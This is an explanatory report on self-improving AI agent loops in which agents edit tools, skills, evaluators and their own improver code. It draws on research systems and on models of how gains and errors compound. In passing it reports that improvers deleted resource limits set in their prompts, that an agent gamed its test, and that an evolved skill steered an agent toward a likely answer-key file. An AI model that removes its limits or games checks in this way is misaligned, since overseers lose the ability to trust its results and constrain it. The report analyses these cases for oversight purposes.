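# AI agents that modify components used by other agents: how such loops work and how they can be overseen

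## What changes when agents maintain parts that other agents use

A language-model agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal step by step. It reads a file or a program's output, chooses an action such as running a command, observes the result and repeats until a stopping condition is met. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers' questions and search large document collections. These agents depend on instructions, tools and stored knowledge, most of which people used to write and update. Agents now do some of this maintenance themselves. They rewrite tool descriptions, save procedures for later tasks, edit the code that runs them and, in some systems, generate data used to retrain the underlying model.

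Several agents often rely on the same tool, saved procedure, prompt, evaluator, piece of control code or model, called a *shared component*. An edit to a shared component changes the behaviour of every agent that uses it (its *dependent agents*), which may include the agent that makes the next edit. A supervisor who reviews one agent's actions can therefore miss the cause of a fault, which may be an edit that a different agent made a week earlier.

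### The parts of an agent

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what surrounds the model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, point out that a model called once is not an agent, whereas the same model inside a loop with tools and memory is. The surroundings are the *harness*: prompts, tools, memory, control code and permissions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, gives much the same definition. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write the state of an agent after *t* rounds of improvement as a pair:

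A(t) = (M(t), H(t))

M stands for the language models with their weights, and H stands for the harness, which is divided into tools, context, memory, skills and code. An improvement method can change any of these.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and changing them requires further training. In SEAL, a method reviewed by Zhou and colleagues, a model writes its own training material, is trained on it, and is rewarded when the material improves its performance. Memory is information that the agent stores outside the model and retrieves when a task needs it. Several agents can share one memory. In a system named KSI, for example, they discuss and refine a common knowledge base across attempts at a task. Tools are operations that the agent can call, such as a search or a database query, and each has a description that the model uses to work out when and how to call it. A skill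 is a saved procedure, usually a text file with optional scripts, that an agent can load for a later task. Workflow code controls when to call the model, what text to give it, and which tool to run next.

Evaluators, meaning anything used to assess the quality of work, need separate treatment. Examples are a test suite, a proof checker, a human rating or a second model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues put them in their own category because "better" has no definite meaning in an improvement loop until an evaluator defines it. Editing an evaluator therefore changes which future edits will look like improvements, whereas editing a tool changes how other agents work.

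The parts also differ in how easily people can inspect and reverse a change. An engineer can compare the old and new versions of a skill side by side and restore the old one. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) contrast this with weight updates, which they say nobody can roll back precisely. A team that kept a copy of the earlier weights can still restore that copy, but it has no comparably exact way to remove one bad update and keep the good ones that followed.

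### The loop from one edit to the next

Zhou and colleagues break a round of improvement into three functions. P constructs a candidate from the current system, F assesses the candidate, and R decides what to retain:

A(t+1) = R(A(t), F(P(A(t))))

The formula describes a single system over time. A shared component adds a step, because the retained version still has to reach the other agents that use it.

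Take an invented case. A software company runs 200 agents that fix bugs and answer questions about its code. All of them use one code-search tool, which returns the passages most relevant to a query, and together they succeed on 70% of their tasks. One agent maintains the tool. It also uses the tool, since it has to find its way around code before it can edit any. Each round of maintenance then has four steps:

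1. The maintainer, in the role of *improver*, studies failed searches and proposes a *candidate*, such as a new rule for ranking results. The version in use at that moment is the *incumbent*.
2. A *promotion gate*, the rule and tests that decide whether a candidate replaces the incumbent, compares the two versions.
3. If the candidate passes, the 200 agents receive it. They keep the models, prompts and permissions they had the day before, but their searches return different passages.
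4. The agents' successes and failures under the new version enter the records from which the maintainer draws its next proposal.

If each agent handles ten tasks a day, the company sees 1,400 successes and 600 failures daily, and an edit that raises or lowers the success rate by five points changes the outcome of at least 100 tasks a day. The last step has a less visible effect, because the evidence for each new edit comes from agents already working with the previous one. If the new ranking rule ranks one directory's files low, agents will open those files less often, and the records will contain less information about what the tool is missing.

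### Private edits, shared edits and edits to the improvement process

A *private edit* changes only the editing agent's own copy of a component. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one example, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own harness, especially its tools, while solving software issues. If one of the company's 200 agents made a faulty patch to its own copy of the search tool, the other 199 would carry on as before.

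A *shared edit* changes a component that other agents use. Anthropic describes an example from its own research system, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Engineers gave an agent a flawed tool; the agent tried it dozens of times, found where calls went wrong and rewrote the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, with no change to the agents themselves. Their speed depended on text that another agent had written, so a mistake in that text would have affected them too. The 40% figure is Anthropic's own, and it measures time rather than the quality of the work.

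An *edit to the improvement process* changes how later edits are made or judged. It may change the improver's instructions, its memory of past attempts, the code it uses to analyse failures, or an evaluator. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a system that changes an evaluator, the Red Queen Gödel Machine. In this system, a reviewer agent gives a preliminary signal on each coding task before the full benchmark runs, and the reviewer evolves together with the coding agent. Such edits create a circularity problem. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, states that a change to the component that checks results needs a judge outside the loop, because the checker cannot settle by itself whether its own replacement is sound.

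One edit can belong to more than one of these classes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, a coding agent that edits its own full codebase. After each evaluation, the best version becomes the next editor. SICA's edits are private, since no other agents depend on the result, and they also change the improver. Edits to the company's search tool are shared and also change the improver. Whenever the maintainer ships a new version to the 200 agents, it also changes the tool it will use to look for the next fault.

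### When repeated improvement is recursive

*Recursive self-improvement* is improvement that strengthens a system's capacity to improve further. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who speculated in the 1960s about machines that design better machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* later formalized it as a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Current authors differ in how strictly they use the term. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, applies it to systems that repeatedly update their components from experience and feedback. Zhou and colleagues also require the updated system to help produce further changes to itself. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, ask whether a retained change alters how the system produces its next improvement.

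By that last test, a long run of gains is not enough for recursion. An improver whose instructions, tools and evaluator are fixed can raise a tool's performance twenty times in a row and still make the twenty-first edit exactly as it made the first. Private and shared edits therefore count as recursive only where the edited part also helps to make or judge later edits. Recursion also does not require a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that it can run through an arrangement of agents, people and automated evaluators, and that a change to one component need not improve the research ability of the whole.

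A change to the improver may also make it worse, or make no difference. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, therefore define recursion by two comparisons. They wrote them for robots, but the logic is general. Let I₀ be an improver without the knowledge it could gain from earlier repairs, and I₁ the same improver with that knowledge. Give both a set of new failures F, let each produce a procedure for teaching a learner, and let J be the score that otherwise identical learners reach. The first condition is

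J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

so that what the improver learned from past repairs makes its next ones better. For the second condition, the improver revises itself. Let I₂ be the revision of I₁ that draws on the acquired knowledge, and I₂* a revision of the same I₁ without access to it. Then

J(I₂(F)) > max{ J(I₁(F)), J(I₂*(F)) }

The new improver must outperform its parent, which rules out a revision that changes nothing. It must also outperform the revision made without the acquired knowledge, which rules out a gain that any revision would have produced.

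Success at the task is a poor substitute for these comparisons. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code, better coding can plausibly lead to better self-modification because both are programming work. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent that writes poetry would not get better at editing its own program by writing better poems. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports that even coding agents show a mismatch between their scores on coding benchmarks and their potential for further self-improvement.

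Zhang and colleagues tested the improver separately. They combined a task agent, which does the work, and an improver (the "meta agent"), which modifies agents, in one editable program, so that the improver could rewrite itself while the language model stayed frozen. They first ran this setup on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and on designing rewards for simulated robots. They then moved the resulting programs to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. There they held the improver fixed, gave it 50 rounds and measured how much better the best new task agent scored on test problems than the starting one. The median gain over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.630 when they transferred both parts, 0.620 when they transferred only the improver, 0.100 when they transferred only the task agent and zero when they transferred neither.

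This comes close to the first condition of Luo and colleagues: with the same starting task agent and the same number of rounds, the experienced improver did far better than the original one. But the starting task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. The advantage also shrank over time. When the improvers could keep revising themselves for 200 rounds, programs with prior experience reached 0.640 and programs without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience helped the improver early on, but the experiment doesn't show whether it raised the eventual level. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement, and in their main experiments the program could not change the rules for evaluating agents and selecting parents.

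For the code-search tool, a rise from 70% to 75% and then to 80% would show that the tool had improved. To show recursion, the company would have to run two trials with the same failures and the same budget, giving the maintainer the new version of the tool in one and the old version in the other, and find that the new version led to a better next edit. This result would meet only the first condition. If both versions led to equally good edits, the loop would be an ordinary one with a fixed improver, and a bad release from it would still reach all 200 agents.

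### Four questions for oversight

Oversight is needed as soon as agents share a component, even if no one has settled whether the loop is recursive. An edit to a shared component raises four questions that hardly arise when an agent edits only its own copy: who is affected, who agreed to the change, who would notice a fault, and who can undo the edit.

An average improvement across a tool's users can hide harm to a smaller group. Suppose 200 agents use a search tool, and a new ranking rule favours recently edited files. The success rate rises from 70% to 74% for 180 of the agents, but falls from 70% to 45% for the 20 that work on an old codebase. If all the agents handle equally many tasks, the overall rate rises to 71.1%, so the release looks like a modest success. The change also affects people and agents who rely on the work of those 20 but never call the tool themselves, so a list of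 the tool's users would miss them.

It is also harder to tell who agreed to a change. A team that adopted the search tool in March agreed to the version it tried then, and an automatic update in June replaces that version without a new decision by the team. Chen and colleagues classify improvement loops by whether a person reviews each change, audits results and controls deployment, or is absent. In the first two arrangements, someone approves the change or its release, but that person may work for the tool's owner and know little about what the dependent agents do.

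A fault in a shared tool can be hard to notice in one agent's results but clear in the pooled results of all the agents that use it. If the success rate drops from 70% to 65%, an agent with ten tasks a day has one extra failure every two days. If tasks succeed or fail independently, chance alone moves that agent's daily count of successes by about 1.4, so its supervisor could easily miss the drop. Across all 200 agents, the same drop means 100 fewer successes a day, against a chance variation of about 20. The company can see the fault within a day if somebody collects the records and compares them by version. The maintainer is badly placed to do this alone because it uses the faulty tool to look for the fault.

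Undoing an edit requires a saved earlier version, the authority to impose it on every dependent agent, and a way to reach them all. Returning dependent agents to an earlier version, called *rollback*, does not reverse what they did while using the edited one. Luo and colleagues remark that rolling back a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has damaged. Similarly, the company's agents may have merged wrong fixes into the code or saved notes based on incomplete searches, and restoring the old search tool will not correct those fixes or notes.

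## How agents produce and distribute improvements

Systems in which agents rewrite agent components differ in what the improving agent sees, what it may edit, how the system chooses among candidates, and who receives the result. Early systems were built to show that a program could improve its own code, and no other agent depended on the outcome. SkillClaw, a 2026 system, copies accepted edits to every user's agent overnight.

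### Early self-editing programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that improves other programs. It asks a language model for several revisions of a piece of code, scores each one with a function supplied for the task, and returns the best. They then gave the program its own code to improve. This required a score for improvers, so they used the average score of the solutions that an improver I produces on a set of tasks D:

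û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

For each task, s is the starting solution, u is the function that scores solutions, and L is the language model. In round t, the current improver works on its own code with this average as its goal:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

The improver receives its own code and a description of û, but not the individual tasks. It may rewrite any part of the program, including the rule for choosing among revisions. The model, the tasks and the scoring functions stay fixed.

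The main test was a puzzle in which a program must work out a hidden rule for labelling strings of ten bits when some of the example labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on new instances of the puzzle rose over one to three rounds, but it fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues also took one improver that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds and applied it, unchanged, to five other problems. It beat the original improver on all five, by between 1.5 points on an assignment problem (20.6% to 22.1%) and 54 points on a logic problem (21.2% to 75.1%).

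Zelikman and colleagues first put resource limits in the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, outside the code that the improver rewrites.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the idea to a working software agent, SICA. An archive holds every version of the agent with its test results. In each round, the best version so far reads the archive, picks an improvement and writes it into a new copy of the code. "Best" combines accuracy, cost and speed:

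U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost counts up to $10 per problem and time up to 300 seconds, and a timeout halves the result. Under these weights, saving a dollar or 30 seconds per problem is worth as much as five more points of accuracy.

SICA's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects, rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. During those rounds, the agent built itself better tools for editing files and for finding where code defines a name. The rate fluctuated, from 47% after nine rounds to 27% after 13 and 53% after 14. The weak thirteenth version did little damage because the best version in the archive makes the next edit, even if it isn't the latest. The 53% probably overstates the agent's ability, since it is the highest of 16 measurements on the same 50 tasks, and with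 so few tasks chance alone moves a rate near 50% by about seven points. The loop produced little improvement on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model already did well.

SICA also began with an overseer, a second model that checks the agent at least every 30 seconds and can cancel its work if it gets stuck or strays from the task. Robeyns and colleagues left the overseer in the code the agent could edit.

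### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would accept a rewrite only with a proof that it helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files, and builds a growing archive of modified versions. Each of its 80 rounds has four steps:

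1. The system samples a parent from the archive.
2. A model reads the parent's code and the record of its work on a benchmark task, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

In the second step, the improver receives a prompt, reprinted in *Hyperagents*, that contains the task, the agent's attempted fix, the benchmark's private tests for that task and their results. The requested change should help on any code, but the tasks used in the search cannot serve as a held-out test because the improver is given their private tests.

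Sampling favours agents that score well and have few offspring. For agent i, with success rate αᵢ and nᵢ working children, the weight is

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

and the chance of selection is wᵢ divided by the sum of all weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of tasks and has four children, one solves 40% and has none, and one solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the system picks the second agent about 65% of the time, the best one 24% and the weakest 11%. No agent short of a perfect score ever drops to zero, which leaves room for a change that lowers the score now and proves useful later. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such dips.

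Because testing is expensive, agents are scored in stages. On SWE-bench, each new agent first attempts ten tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. An agent that then solves over 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive moves on to a 200-task evaluation.

On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the best agent solved 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%. The Polyglot result is more reliable because most of the tasks in the full benchmark were not used in the search. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that did guide the search, the same agent scored 38.0%, about seven points higher. The changes were ordinary engineering: viewing files by line range, replacing a single passage instead of the whole file, and having a model pick the best of several attempts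 at a task.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. SWE-bench performance reached 23.0% without the archive, when each agent could build only on the latest working version; 39.7% when the system always chose the best agent as the parent; and 39.0% when the original agent made every edit. With a fixed editor, the system still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained by the full system, and the archive made a larger difference than self-editing did. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, revises the sampling rule. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, it guides the search with a measure taken over an agent and its descendants, called a clade.

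In the experiment most relevant to shared components, Zhang and colleagues kept the evolved harness and changed the model inside it. They had evolved the SWE-bench harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%; with o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The gains were much smaller on Polyglot, where the agents had used o3-mini to solve the tasks. There, the evolved harness raised the score from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

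Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot results barely do. Both Claude models started at more than twice o3-mini's original score, so much of the evolved code may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models did not have. If agents with different models shared this harness, the same release could greatly improve one agent's results and barely affect another's.

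Gains also carried over between benchmarks, more from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 20.0%.

In this design, a change passes only from parent to child, so a faulty edit affects only the branch that grows from it. The researchers ran all the agents in isolated environments and did not deploy any of them. Agents could not edit the archive, the sampling rule or the scoring, although one agent in a side experiment still found a way to game its test.

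### Hyperagents and the editable improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change the human-written prompt that directed its edits. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al., 2026), a paper with the same lead author, removes this restriction by placing the improver in the same editable program as the task agent. The improver's starting instruction is simply to modify any part of the code. It also receives the results of earlier evaluations and the number of rounds left.

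From there it can change prompts, tools, memory and control flow, including how it diagnoses failures. The rule for sampling parents stays fixed in the main experiments. It is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, but compares each agent's score with the average of the current top three instead of a fixed 50%, so a score that was high early in a run counts for less once the archive has improved.

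Making the improver editable gave no clear advantage on coding. Performance on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The other two tasks, which were further from programming, were predicting conference decisions (paper review) and writing the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot (reward design). In reward design, the improver worked with a robot that had to walk forward, but the final test was to write a rule that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping. The table shows median test scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

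| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with prompts that people adapted to the task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros in paper review exaggerate the progress because the starting agent's answers were in the wrong format, as in the mathematics test. An existing reviewer agent built by people scored 0.630, which is within the 95% confidence interval for Hyperagents (0.590 to 0.750). The difference between Hyperagents and the version with adapted prompts is not statistically significant on either task. The experiment therefore supports the claim that making an improver editable can save people the work of customising it. The editable improver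 did about as well as the one people had customised, and significantly better than a fixed improver that started from the same simple instruction.

According to the logs, the improver gave itself code to track scores across generations and a memory file for its conclusions. It noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers. It later noted that an attempt to correct this had gone too far, so that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The next edit added explicit thresholds for rejection.

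Zhang and colleagues credit such habits for the experienced improver's success when they moved it to mathematics grading. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine with adapted prompts produced a median gain of zero in the same transfer, so experience on the earlier tasks was not enough by itself. The confidence interval for moving only the task agent runs from 0 to 0.560, so the split of the benefit between the improver and the task agent is less certain than the medians suggest.

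Another trial avoids the problem of answer formats by starting from ProofAutoGrader, a grader that already worked. After 200 rounds with a transferred improver, the grader's accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain is a more realistic estimate of what the method adds to a competent component. In all these trials, researchers chose and transferred the programs themselves.

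### SkillClaw and the shared skill library

A shared skill library can spread an edit to agents that did not help make it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) examines 124 papers on skill libraries that change with use and on related topics, 103 of them from 2026. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a library of this kind for OpenClaw, software for running personal assistant agents. All the users' agents share the same skills. Each agent's prompt includes a catalogue of these skills, and the agent loads the ones that seem relevant to its task.

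One round of improvement takes a day and a night:

1. During the day, the system records each session, including the user's request, the agent's actions, the output and errors from its tools, and the final answer.
2. It groups the sessions by the skills they used. Sessions that used no skill form a separate group.
3. An agent called the evolver, which acts as the improver, reads each group alongside the current skill. It refines the skill, creates a new one, or skips the group and changes nothing.
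4. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, using the environments of users who are idle. A model compares the outcomes and accepts the new version if it performs better.
5. The system copies accepted skills to all agents for the next day. Rejected candidates stay on file and reach no one.

The records keep the intermediate steps because, according to Ma and colleagues, most faults in skills are procedural. A wrongly formatted argument or a missing check can ruin a task without leaving a trace in the final answer. Grouping the records by skill brings together evidence that no single user has. If a procedure works for five people and fails for three, the evolver can look for what the three cases have in common. Ma and colleagues call this a "natural ablation", but the term is too strong, because the sessions show where a skill succeeds and fails but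 not how the same agents would have done without it.

The evolver's instructions favour small changes. It should keep whatever successful sessions support, leave technical details such as network ports alone unless several sessions show that they have changed, and make no change when in doubt. It should also check whether the skill caused a failure, since the agent may have ignored correct advice or an outside service may have broken down. It can also rewrite a skill's description alone, which affects when agents load the skill but not the procedure.

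Ma and colleagues tested the system with eight simulated users over six rounds. The tasks came from WildClawBench, a set of 60 long tasks in six categories, and the results cover four of those categories. The first two number columns below give the scores on days 1 and 6. The last two count the nights when the evolver offered new skill text and the nights when the system accepted it.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain (points) | Nights with new text | Nights accepted |
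|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | 3 | 1 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 11.82 | 5 | 1 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | 6 | 1 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 | 5 | 3 |

The system accepted new text on 6 of 19 occasions, all by the third night. Three of the six involved the same skill, a fallback for when an agent lacks the credentials to upload code. The other three were a clearer procedure for summarising workplace messages, a check that an input file exists, and a check that a working directory is set up correctly. By the system's own measure, most of the evolver's proposals were no better than what the agents already had. This fits a finding that Chen and colleagues cite from SkillsBench, a benchmark for skills. Skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language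 models brought no measurable gain.

The gains did not follow changes to the skills. The search score rose from 30.00% to 34.55% on day 4, and the safety score rose from 24.00% to 32.00% on day 5, but on the night before each rise the system had only retested existing skills without changing their text. The safety score did not change after the three nights of accepted safety edits. Ma and colleagues explain the search gains as a sequence of improvements, but their record of nightly decisions contains only one accepted search skill.

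The way the scores were recorded is a more likely explanation. The scores stay identical to two decimal places for days, which would be surprising if agents had repeated the tasks each day. The table seems to carry forward the best nightly result so far, so noise can raise a score but never lower it. Without the two unexplained rises, the gains are 6.33 points in social interaction, 7.27 in search, 10.23 in creative work and none in safety. These gains are small for a test of this size. With sixty tasks in six categories, each category has about ten, so a single task can move a category's score by around ten points.

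In a smaller experiment on three custom requests, one round of evolution raised the average score from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the new skill supplied facts about the environment that the agent had lacked, such as the output path. The score for working out deadlines, which depends more on judgement, rose by only 6.9 points.

In a more ambiguous example, an evolved skill for an object-detection task advised the agent to search nearby folders when an expected file was missing. Ma and colleagues credit the skill with leading the agent to useful files, including one named gt_boxes.json. In this field "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", so the file may have contained the correct answers.

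In the main experiment, one model, Qwen3-Max, carried out the users' tasks, wrote the skill edits and judged the nightly comparisons. A kind of error that the model does not recognise can therefore occur during the day, escape the evolver's analysis and pass the comparison at night. The comparison also used tasks from the same day's sessions that had prompted the edit, so it was not a held-out test. Ma and colleagues state that the deployed skills cannot get worse over time because the system accepts only improvements, but this depends on the comparison being accurate.

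### What stays fixed and how far a change travels

The five designs give the improver different amounts of freedom and send its work different distances.

| System | What the improver may edit | What stays fixed | Who receives an accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Its own code | Model, tasks, scoring functions | The improver in the next round |
| SICA | The agent's whole codebase, including the overseer | Model weights, benchmarks, the formula for "best" | Later versions of the agent |
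| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's codebase | Model, diagnosis prompt, scoring, parent sampling | Descendants in the archive |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the improver | Model, evaluator, task data, parent sampling in the main experiments | Descendants, and new projects to which researchers move the program |
| SkillClaw | Shared skills | Model, the evolver's instructions, the nightly comparison | Every user's agent on the next day |

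Hyperagents has more freedom to make changes than SkillClaw, but its changes spread less widely. It can rewrite almost everything about how it works, but its edits stay in an isolated archive unless a researcher takes them out. SkillClaw's evolver can change only the text of skills, but those changes go to people who did not ask for them and may not know about them. Chen and colleagues find similar limits across the wider literature, where systems usually evolve one isolated component and test it against a fixed benchmark.

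SkillClaw is also the least recursive of the five. Better skills help the users' agents, but the evolver works from the same instructions on the sixth night as on the first. Only its evidence changes, because the session records come from agents using the skills it wrote earlier. Its edits spread only through the last step of the round, when the system copies skills to everyone.

That step requires no extra evidence as the number of users grows. A candidate has to beat the incumbent on some of the day's tasks, whether it will be released to eight agents or eight thousand. Delivering a skill also doesn't guarantee that it helps. Li cites Skillflow-Bench, where agents could use skills often and still gain little from them.

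To develop the skills it copies to all users, SkillClaw uploads their full sessions to a central engine, including their requests and the output of their tools. Chen and colleagues mention other work that combines skills across users without sharing the raw records. This protects privacy, but it gives whoever maintains the library less evidence about why a skill failed.

None of the five systems combines an editable improver with automatic delivery to other people's agents, though the parts needed to do so already exist separately. In Hyperagents, a poor change to the improver produces a weak branch, which the sampling rule tends not to select. In a system that also delivered its edits as SkillClaw does, the same change could affect every later skill the improver wrote, and each accepted skill would reach all users the next day.

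## How gains and errors compound

A loop that runs for months can make hundreds of changes. Its long-run effect depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before it, and on how often an accepted change does harm.

### How a series of gains adds up

Suppose the maintainer's first edit lets the company's agents complete 10% more work for the same money, and every later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. If the first gain is *g*, the total after *n* rounds is

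g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If the first round adds a gain of g and each later gain is r times the one before, the total gain approaches g/(1 − r) when r is below 1. With g = 10% and r = 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 20%. With r = 0.9, they add up to 100%, so output approaches twice its starting level. When r is exactly 1, every round adds another 10% of the starting level, and the total grows without limit. When r is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

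In these totals, every gain is a share of the starting output. If each gain instead multiplies the output already reached, the totals become 21% and 165%, which are still finite.

The first few rounds give little evidence of which case applies. After three rounds, the total is 27% with r = 0.9 and 33% with r = 1.1, although it eventually levels off only with r = 0.9. The chance error on SICA's 50-task benchmark is about seven points, too large to distinguish these totals reliably.

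The formula also does not show whether one gain causes the next, since a fixed improver that repairs the easiest faults first also produces a series of shrinking gains. To isolate the recursive part, let r be only the further improvement that a gain causes. The same sum then gives the total improvement that results from a single gain.

### What raises or lowers r

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a causal version of r for AI research and calls it a reproduction number:

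R = χa / σ

Here *a* measures how strongly a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of further AI research, *χ* is the fraction of that potential increase that remains after testing, integration and deployment, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

In the code-search example, better search raises a if it helps the maintainer find the next fault. The promotion gate affects χ because a useful edit contributes nothing to the next round if the gate rejects it or it waits weeks for a reviewer. σ grows as the maintainer runs out of easy faults. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) respond to the complaint that AI takes only the low-hanging fruit by comparing an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples.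 A new search method can lower σ again by making a new set of fixes possible.

Steps that the loop cannot improve also hold r down. If an agent spends six of every ten minutes searching and four reading, even instant search would leave the four minutes of reading, so improving the search tool can make the agent at most 2.5 times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls because AI does not speed up every part. Some components also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

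Burtsev's example of weak amplification starts with a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, which gives R = 0.75. As capability rises, more of the potential gain gets through the pipeline and R climbs to about 1.06. Progress then becomes harder, and R falls back to about 0.75 by the time capability is halfway to the limit of the current research approach. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured them.

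In the basic model, extra money, staff or computing power speeds up research without changing R. A company that hires more engineers to repair its search tool gets each gain sooner, but each gain need not contribute any more to the next. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that R exceeds 1. Feedback can also save a lot of time when R stays below 1. In one such scenario, it cuts the time to get 80% of the way to the limit from 96 years to 74.

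Sharing improvements can raise the combined figure above 1 even when no participant's own figure reaches 1. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to 0.6 times that gain in the same company's next round. Without sharing, a gain of 10 leads to 6, then 3.6, and fades. If each company also copies the other's improvements and gets 0.5 times the original gain from them, a gain of 10 at one company leads to 6 there and 5 at the other. The total is 11 in that round and 12.1 in the next. Burtsev proves the general result for any number of organisations, using the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that shows how strongly each one's gains feed the others.

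In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three organisations that share freely go from 50% to 80% of the limit in 2.8 years, while three closed laboratories take 6.1 years. The sharing organisations also use a fifth less research effort. The scenario assumes that copied improvements work well for the recipient. An experiment to test this assumption would give the same total compute to improvers that share their edits and to improvers that work alone. Without that control, sharing could look better only because more compute went into each edit.

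### How harmful changes accumulate

If each accepted change has a chance *p* of being harmful, and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* changes is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each release independently has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful change, the chance of at least one harmful change in 100 releases is 63%, and the expected number is one. At one release a day, the chance of at least one passes 50% on day 69.

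A promotion gate that is ten times better, with p = 0.1%, reduces the risk over 100 changes to about 10%. If the improver then makes ten times as many changes in the same period, the risk over that period returns to 63%. A faster loop therefore needs a more accurate gate to keep the risk per period constant.

Errors also matter more as gains shrink. Suppose a harmful change reduces the company's output by 50% of its starting level. If each change has a 1% chance of being harmful, the expected loss is half a percentage point in every round, while the expected gain keeps falling. With a first gain of 10% and r = 0.5, the sixth gain is about 0.3 points, less than the expected loss. With r = 0.9, the gain first falls below the expected loss in round 30. From then on, the company would do better on average to stop accepting changes. Finding and reversing faults quickly would reduce the loss and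 make further rounds worthwhile.

The assumption that errors are independent can fail because one bad edit can cause others. For example, a faulty ranking rule may hide the files that the maintainer needs for its next repair. If each harmful change leads on average to *e* more, and *e* is below 1, one original fault produces an average of 1/(1 − *e*) harmful changes in all, or two for *e* = 0.5 and ten for *e* = 0.9. An unsafe skill that stays in a library could keep causing harmful changes for as long as agents load it.

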